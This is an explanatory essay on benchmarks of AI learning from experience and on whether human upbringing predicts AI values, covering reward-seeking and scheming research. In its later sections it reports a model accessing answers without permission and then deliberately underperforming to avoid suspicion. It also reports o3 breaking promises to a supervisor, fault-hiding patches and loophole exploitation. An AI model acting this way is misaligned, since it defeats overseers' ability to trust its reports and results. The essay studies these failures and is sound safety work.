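| What the model keeps from earlier rounds | Kimi K3, best | Kimi K3, gain | Opus 5, best | Opus 5, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
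| Nothing | 54.7 | +0.3 | 53.4 | −5.1 |
| Complete records | 63.3 | +16.9 | 60.9 | +11.4 |
| Written lessons (Reflexion) | 61.6 | +14.8 | 64.8 | +11.6 |
| A prompt rewritten between rounds (EvoTest) | 62.4 | +1.8 | 66.1 | +9.4 |

For Kimi K3, the complete records gave the highest peak and the largest gain. A summary can turn a hasty conclusion into a rule. In the gem game, after one combination failed, EvoTest added an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. A model that still has the original record can find that those other combinations were never tried. With Opus 5, however, both kinds of summary led to higher peaks than the complete records did, so the advantage of complete records depends on the model.

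Every model did better in a harness where it could choose when to look back at old results or run a calculation. Opus 5 scored 74.5 in OpenCode, the general coding harness used for the main table, and 81.8 in Claude Code, which Anthropic developed for its own models. The Claude Code score is higher than that of the newer Opus 5.5 in OpenCode. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 57.0 to 74.3 in OpenAI's Codex. Scores on this benchmark therefore depend on both the model and the harness, as they do on ARC-AGI-3.

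In half of the games, the characters, objects or layouts changed between rounds but the underlying rule stayed the same. For comparison, Li and colleagues also ran versions of these games in which nothing changed. Claude Sonnet 5's slope was 4.90 in the unchanging versions and 2.23 in the changing ones. Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51, and Qwen's rose slightly. Weaker agents sometimes chose the third dish on a menu because it had been right before, even though the menu had changed.

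### Improvement by the hour

Most work isn't divided into rounds as games often are, so *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, tracks agents' performance over time. Its 134 tasks include improving large programs, analysing scientific data and proving theorems. People with relevant expertise needed an average of 57 hours per task. Agents had at least 12 hours on each, could test their work as they went, and could submit it to a hidden judge for scores or comments.

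The average score over all tasks followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling the agent approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the rise is. Suppose the ceiling is 60 points, t_mid is 2 hours and β is 1:

| Hours of work | Score | Points left to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 |
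| 8 | 48 | 12 |
| 16 | 53.3 | 6.7 |

This curve is called a log-sigmoid because it is S-shaped when each step along the time axis is a doubling. For each of the five models in the study, the curve explained at least 99.7% of the variation in the average score over time. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours also predicted scores for the rest of the 12 hours to within about a point. Among leading models released since September 2025, the speed of learning doubled roughly every three months.

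*EdgeBench* offers an explanation for the shape. Imagine that a task consists of many small pieces of progress, and each finished piece makes others easier. Let x be the share of the pieces that an agent has finished. If every finished piece helps every unfinished one equally, progress depends on how many there are of each:

dx / d(ln t) = β · x · (1 − x)

Solving this equation gives the log-sigmoid, with x equal to S/S_max. The rate is per unit of log time, so an agent needs twice as long for each further step even if the task gets no harder. That slowdown is part of what a theory of learning should explain. Other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points instead of 0.39, so the data give little reason to prefer this mechanism over others.

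Late in the run, the remaining gap shrinks roughly as a power of time, as in the power law of practice, but this resemblance to human practice curves could mislead. That law came largely from averaging people who improved in different ways, and averaging may also explain the agents' curve. On individual tasks, agents had long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and some reversals. The average would match the first three rows of the table exactly if every task jumped from zero to its final score at once, with a third of the jumps happening within one hour, half within two and two thirds within four.

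The curve also uses the best score so far, which can't go down. An agent that kept trying at random without learning anything would improve on this measure too. In one check against this explanation, *EdgeBench* reports that agents that continued from their earlier work did better than agents that started afresh several times. People did not work on the tasks under the same timed conditions, so the benchmark has no human curve for comparison.

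### What the tests leave out

A person who finishes Epoch AI's ten playthroughs will still know something about the game months later, but the model's weights don't change, so it keeps what it gained only in its notes and summaries. Generality Labs, which audited EBR-bench for Epoch AI in July, found that the agents' notes often contradicted themselves and filled up with anecdotes instead of strategy. It suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether a model keeps good notes without being told to. Gains on the benchmark therefore reflect note-taking as much as learning in the human sense.

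Machines have an advantage over people within a single session. The visitors who played ARC-AGI-3 had no notepad and had to remember what each key did, while Astra could write down the position of every object. But the models lose what they learned when someone deletes their notes after the session. A few developers are trying to change this. One entry on the community leaderboard keeps updating its weights from game to game and has a self-reported score of 63.1% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

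ARC Prize's count of actions also leaves out reasoning and tool use, so a model can work through thousands of possible moves before making one. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. Byrnes's objection to practice "in its head" applies here as well. People also think before they move, but half of the human attempts at these games lasted less than 7.4 minutes, which leaves little time for simulating alternatives. Taking fewer actions still matters if each one is slow, expensive or dangerous. *EdgeBench* limits time instead, so long reasoning leaves an agent less time to act.

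Prior knowledge is the hardest factor to control. While testing Gemini 3 on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, ARC Prize noticed that the model correctly matched numbers to colours, although nobody had given it the code. ARC Prize took this as evidence that similar puzzles were well represented in the model's training data, and warned that a company could generate and solve millions of them. ARC-AGI-3 had been public for about five months when Astra played it. Outsiders can't see Astra's training data, so they can't tell how much of the rise from under 1% came from practising similar games.

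The counterintuitive rules in Learn2Play Bench solve part of this problem. Models that kept nothing between rounds gained almost nothing or got worse, so most of the other models' gains must have come from experience during the test. But training can also teach a model how to learn. A model trained on thousands of unfamiliar games may be able to test a strange rule it has never seen before. The students had also played games before, but nobody recorded how many.

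## Does human upbringing predict what values trained AI systems will have?

Feedback can change what people care about as well as what they can do. A child whose parents praise sharing may become an adult who shares when nobody is watching. Developers would like training to do something similar for AI systems.

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner and a co-author argued in *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* that researchers should study how people acquire values. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.) People are the only known general learners that acquire values partly through reward, so a theory of how AI systems will acquire values should also explain how people do. The theory that a learner trained by reward must end up caring only about reward fails this test, because people also care about their families.

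### Reward without a desire for reward

In another essay that year, Turner explained further that in policy-gradient training, reward only determines how strongly an update reinforces what the learner has just done. The method doesn't require the policy to represent the reward or aim for more of it. Turner gives the example of someone who refuses an addictive drug because they expect it to be extremely rewarding and don't want to become a person who cares mainly about the drug. Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but the proofs assume that the learner tries everything often enough.

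We can see how much depends on trying things from the slope of the average reward J. Under the softmax rule, if the policy takes action a with probability π(a) and the action earns R(a), the slope with respect to the strength of that action is

π(a) · (R(a) − J)

Suppose J is 1. If the learner takes an action half the time and it earns 1.5, its slope is 0.25. If the learner takes an action once in a million attempts and it earns 1,000, its slope is only 0.001, so on average it affects learning much less.

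A learner that makes enough attempts will eventually find even a rare rewarded action. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, so it would have taken a one-in-a-million action about five times, and training can make a big adjustment after a single rare success. A person who makes a few dozen attempts would almost certainly never find that action. People's values may therefore be fairly safe from strange rewards partly because people learn from so little experience, a protection that current AI systems don't have.

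### How much of kindness is inborn?

Byrnes agrees that people learn from reward, but he thinks human kindness depends on what the brain finds rewarding. In his view, people have inborn social drives that make helping a friend pleasant and imagining the friend's contempt unpleasant. A designer who copied the brain's way of learning but left out these drives would get a capable learner that cared about nobody. Byrnes suspects the drives are not very complicated, but no one yet knows how to write them as a reward function.

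Studies of children provide some support for inborn differences. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues used teachers' ratings of about 3,700 pairs of seven-year-old twins to study callousness, meaning a lack of guilt and concern for others. Genetic differences accounted for about two thirds of the gap between extremely callous children and the rest, and growing up in the same home accounted for almost none of it. Nearly all the children had someone to look after them, so the study doesn't show that children would become kind without care.

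In 2016 Luke Hyde and colleagues reported on 561 adopted children. Those whose biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour were more callous at 27 months, although they had little or no contact with these mothers. The link was weaker when the adoptive mother gave the child a lot of positive reinforcement, such as praise. Both inheritance and upbringing seem to matter, and the same upbringing can affect different children differently. AI systems differ from children far more than children differ from one another, so we should expect upbringing to be a weaker guide to how AI systems will turn out.

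Adults also behave well for reasons that have little to do with their upbringing. Someone who returns a lost wallet may be honest, or may worry about what the neighbours would think. *Alignment is social* argues that human societies face their own alignment problem, getting self-interested people to act in ways that benefit others. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems are not subject to the social norms and institutions that constrain people. Judging by how well most adults behave would therefore overestimate how much a good upbringing alone could do for an AI system.

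### The Era of Experience

In 2025 David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton published *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect progress from human data to slow and propose agents that learn mainly by acting in the world over months or years. Rewards would come from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks, rather than from people's opinions of each action.

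Silver and Sutton also describe a way to keep such agents aligned. A neural network would turn the user's request into a reward by choosing and combining measurements. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The user would sometimes say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward to reflect that. If an agent started making too many paperclips, the network would respond to signs of human concern by changing the reward before the agent did serious damage. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people change the targets they set for each other when someone games them. They accept that the method doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

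Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future AI will be reinforcement learning agents, closer to DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero than to a language model, but he thinks the plan for aligning them would fail. An agent rewarded for satisfying its user can earn that reward by being helpful, but also by deceiving or pressuring the user or interfering with the measurements. Developers usually deal with such problems by watching the agent, correcting the reward and retraining. This works only while they can see the bad behaviour and the agent can't prevent the correction.

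Byrnes makes a related argument in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* about "behaviorist" rewards, which depend only on what an observer can see from outside. Suppose a supervisor penalises every theft they detect. A learner that steals only when nobody can detect it avoids the penalty just as well as one that never steals, and it also keeps what it takes. A person, however, can feel guilty at the mere thought of stealing. To get the same effect in an AI system, a designer would need a reward that depended on the system's internal reasoning, which developers can so far read only in part.

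A commenter on that post objects that training tasks are currently short, so secretly gaining power would rarely earn an agent more reward before the task ends. Byrnes worries that training on short tasks could still produce long-term aims by accident. The commenter accepts this but says it means that scheming might happen, not that the approach is doomed. That seems right, since the argument shows that such a reward doesn't rule out scheming, but not how often training would produce it.

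Byrnes doesn't think today's language models prove him wrong. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he expects old failures to return with the next kind of AI, because its reward functions will be written in code instead of natural language. Silver and Sutton's network is between these two cases, since it could interpret a request in ordinary words but would turn it into measurements.

Even a reward that captures what people ask for can go wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them. Someone who wants to be fit may reward walking because they believe it will help, but an agent rewarded for the number of steps can earn just as much by putting the step counter on a dog. Ho's teachers made this kind of mistake when they praised the dog they were training for every step on the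 path, although they wanted it to reach the house.

### Prizes, threats and explanations

Rewarding children can also have the opposite of the intended effect. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a certificate with a gold star for drawing. Others got the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest got nothing. One to two weeks later, the researchers put the pens out during free play without offering prizes.

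| What the children got for drawing | Share of free play later spent drawing |
|---|---|
| A prize they had expected | 8.6% |
| A surprise prize | 18.1% |
| No prize | 16.7% |

The simple learning rule doesn't predict this. If drawing is worth 0.5 to a child and a prize adds another 0.5, the child's estimate rises towards 1 while the prizes continue, then falls back towards 0.5, but never below it, when they stop. The children should therefore have drawn at least as much as before. Lepper and his colleagues suggested that, because of the promise, the children came to believe they were drawing to get the prize. A child might also conclude that drawing must be a chore if adults have to offer a prize for it. In either case, the effect of the reward depends on why the child thinks it is there, as in the work on praise as communication.

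Psychologists have argued for decades about how often rewards reduce people's interest in an activity. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 experiments and concluded that this happens only in limited circumstances. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments and found that expected material rewards lowered the time people later chose to spend on an activity by 0.36 standard deviations. Praise raised it by 0.33 on average, but the benefit was clear for college students and not for children. Cameron and her colleagues replied in 2001 that Deci's team had focused on interesting tasks, and that rewards increase people's interest in dull ones.

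Both sides found that promising people a prize just for doing something they already enjoy tends to make them less interested in it afterwards. They mainly disagree about how many rewards in schools and workplaces are like that.

In 1967 Martin Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein reported that children whose mothers explained how bad behaviour affected other people tended to show more guilt after doing wrong than children whose mothers relied on force and threats. This kind of study can't show that the explanations caused the guilt, because it is easier to reason with a child who already behaves well.

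Experiments provide better evidence. In 1965 Jonathan Freedman told young boys not to play with an attractive toy robot, threatening some of them severely and others mildly. Nearly all of them obeyed at the time. Weeks later, when nobody was threatening them and they could play with any toy, the severely threatened boys were more than twice as likely as the mildly threatened boys to play with the robot. Ross Parke's experiments found that children who had heard a reason for leaving a toy alone were less likely to touch it when an adult left the room. These short experiments with toys are weak evidence of how a child's character develops over years, but they show that children who obey equally well under supervision may behave differently without it.

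In 1995, Grazyna Kochanska and Nazan Aksan looked for early signs of this difference in 103 toddlers and preschoolers. Some followed their mothers' instructions willingly, while others followed them only while their mothers kept prompting them. The willing children were more likely to leave forbidden toys alone when their mothers were away.

### Does training make models seek reward?

The AI equivalent of the child who needs prompting is a model that does what its developers want only because it expects the grader to reward it for doing so. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a system as having a reward-seeking motivation if it tends to choose actions that it believes will lead to high reward. This description is used to predict what the system does and doesn't imply that it has feelings or desires.

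Reward-seeking is hard to detect because it looks like good behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To test for it, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what a model believes about its grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They made two copies of each model and trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code while OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

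The method depends on the conflict between the two authorities. In an earlier version, the documents described only one authority's preference, and a model that served a different authority often assumed that authority wanted the same thing. The researchers tested the improved method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority in most tests, but in three of the four sets of tasks the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader.

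They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented EU law. This increase was clear on some kinds of task and uncertain on others. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the balance between the two sides changed comparatively little.

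Another test was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

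Reversing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by 68 in the late one. In both cases, the model believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, so it may already have expected graders to reward completion.

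The result may not apply to all models. In December 2026, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR. Olmo probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so both results could be correct. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

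Cheating alone is weaker evidence of reward-seeking. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without instruction. But a model can learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without considering what the grader will reward.

The o3 results are compatible with Turner's argument that learners don't have to make reward their goal, but they weaken the comparison with people. Hardly anyone knows what their dopamine cells are doing, whereas a language model's training data includes text about graders and reward, so the model has the concepts it needs to aim for them. A student who asks whether something will be in the exam is a closer human counterpart.

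### Why varied training may matter

Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, where s is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, and r is the reward, the change in the trait's share is

change in share = Cov(r, s) / average r

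Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and those answers succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40%. If training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the share that mention the grader rises by the covariance between mentioning it and reward (0.05) divided by the average reward (0.5). That is an increase of 0.1, from 50% to 60%. GRPO's updates are different, but in a small GRPO experiment, traits correlated with reward also spread, even though the reward did not depend on them.

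*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a broader framework for measuring which training pressures spread a trait. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to a similar hypothesis, that reward-seeking needs more varied training to become dominant when it is rarer at the start.

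To see why, suppose a trick that works on one task starts with odds of 1 to 100, while reasoning about the grader works on every task but starts at 1 to 10,000. Each round of training doubles the odds of a strategy that works. After 20 rounds on one task, the odds of both strategies have doubled 20 times, so the trick keeps its hundredfold lead. If the 20 rounds are spread evenly over ten tasks, the odds of each task's trick double only twice and reach 1 to 25, while the odds of reasoning about the grader double 20 times and reach about 105 to 1.

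But doing what the developers intend also works on every task, provided the graders reward it, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over good intentions. Grading errors do favour reward-seeking. Suppose graders reward the intended behaviour 95% of the time and something else the other 5%, and a perfect reward-seeker always knows which they will reward. If each round changes the odds in proportion to reward, the odds of reward-seeking relative to good intentions grow by a factor of 169 over 100 rounds. If graders are right 99% of the time, the factor is only 2.7.

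Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that training could favour, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can make them less likely through inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training that it may exploit a flawed test. A model that then exploits the test isn't disobeying anyone, so the reward doesn't reinforce disobedience. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still have undesirable effects. As in the findings on children, changing the reason given for a behaviour changes what the learner takes from the same reward.

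Developers can also reward good conduct directly, which is closer to how parents raise children. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports that OpenAI improved a model's behaviour on various other alignment tests by rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations. Samyani and Jozdien got similar results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B after 100 training steps, or 51,200 answers, and the model became harder to talk into playing a harmful character. The effect was much weaker on the other models they tried, perhaps because their training data was not good enough or newer models had less room to improve. These results show that good conduct can spread beyond the situations used in training, but a reward-seeking model could also do well on the tests if it recognised what they measured.

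### Understanding an evaluator or pleasing one

The dog in the yard needed only three responses to work out that its teacher probably wanted it to go to the house. But a dog that only wanted praise could make the same inference and go there too.

While the teacher's mistakes are random, feedback can't distinguish these two dogs. Suppose the teacher judges 90% of actions correctly, and let p be the probability that an action is what the teacher wants. The chance of praise is

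0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

This rises with p, so the action most likely to be right is always the one most likely to earn praise. The two learners part only when some wrong actions look better to the evaluator than right ones. Imagine an AI system that has to repair a program:

| Option | Chance that it is what the user wants | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| A thorough repair that leaves one test failing | 95% | 70% |
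| A patch that hides the fault and passes every test | 5% | 90% |

A system will choose the repair if it uses feedback to learn what the user wants, but the patch if it uses feedback to predict approval. Ordinary training makes systems more likely to choose the patch, because it earns more reward.

Researchers can try to tell the two kinds of system apart as Kochanska did with toddlers, by observing how they behave without supervision. This is harder with a model, because it may still treat the situation as a test. When the conflict between users and graders appeared in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents partly to avoid this problem.

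Systems may also hide what they have done. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which a model gained access to the correct answers without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would have looked suspicious, so the score alone would not have exposed what it had done.

Looking inside the model can help, but evidence that it represents the grader isn't enough to show what it values. Anthropic found that interfering with Claude Fable 5's internal representation of graders changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. But a learner sincerely trying to understand feedback also has to represent the person or program giving it, so the test is whether it follows the grader or the user when they disagree.

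Developers could test that directly by giving a system good evidence that its evaluator will miss a certain kind of error, then checking whether the system avoids such errors or points them out. They would have to judge the result with a more careful evaluator than the one the system expects. These checks require a lot of resources, but developers would learn more about the system's aims from a few of them on cases where the usual grader is likely to be wrong than from thousands of ordinary evaluations on cases where the grader is right.
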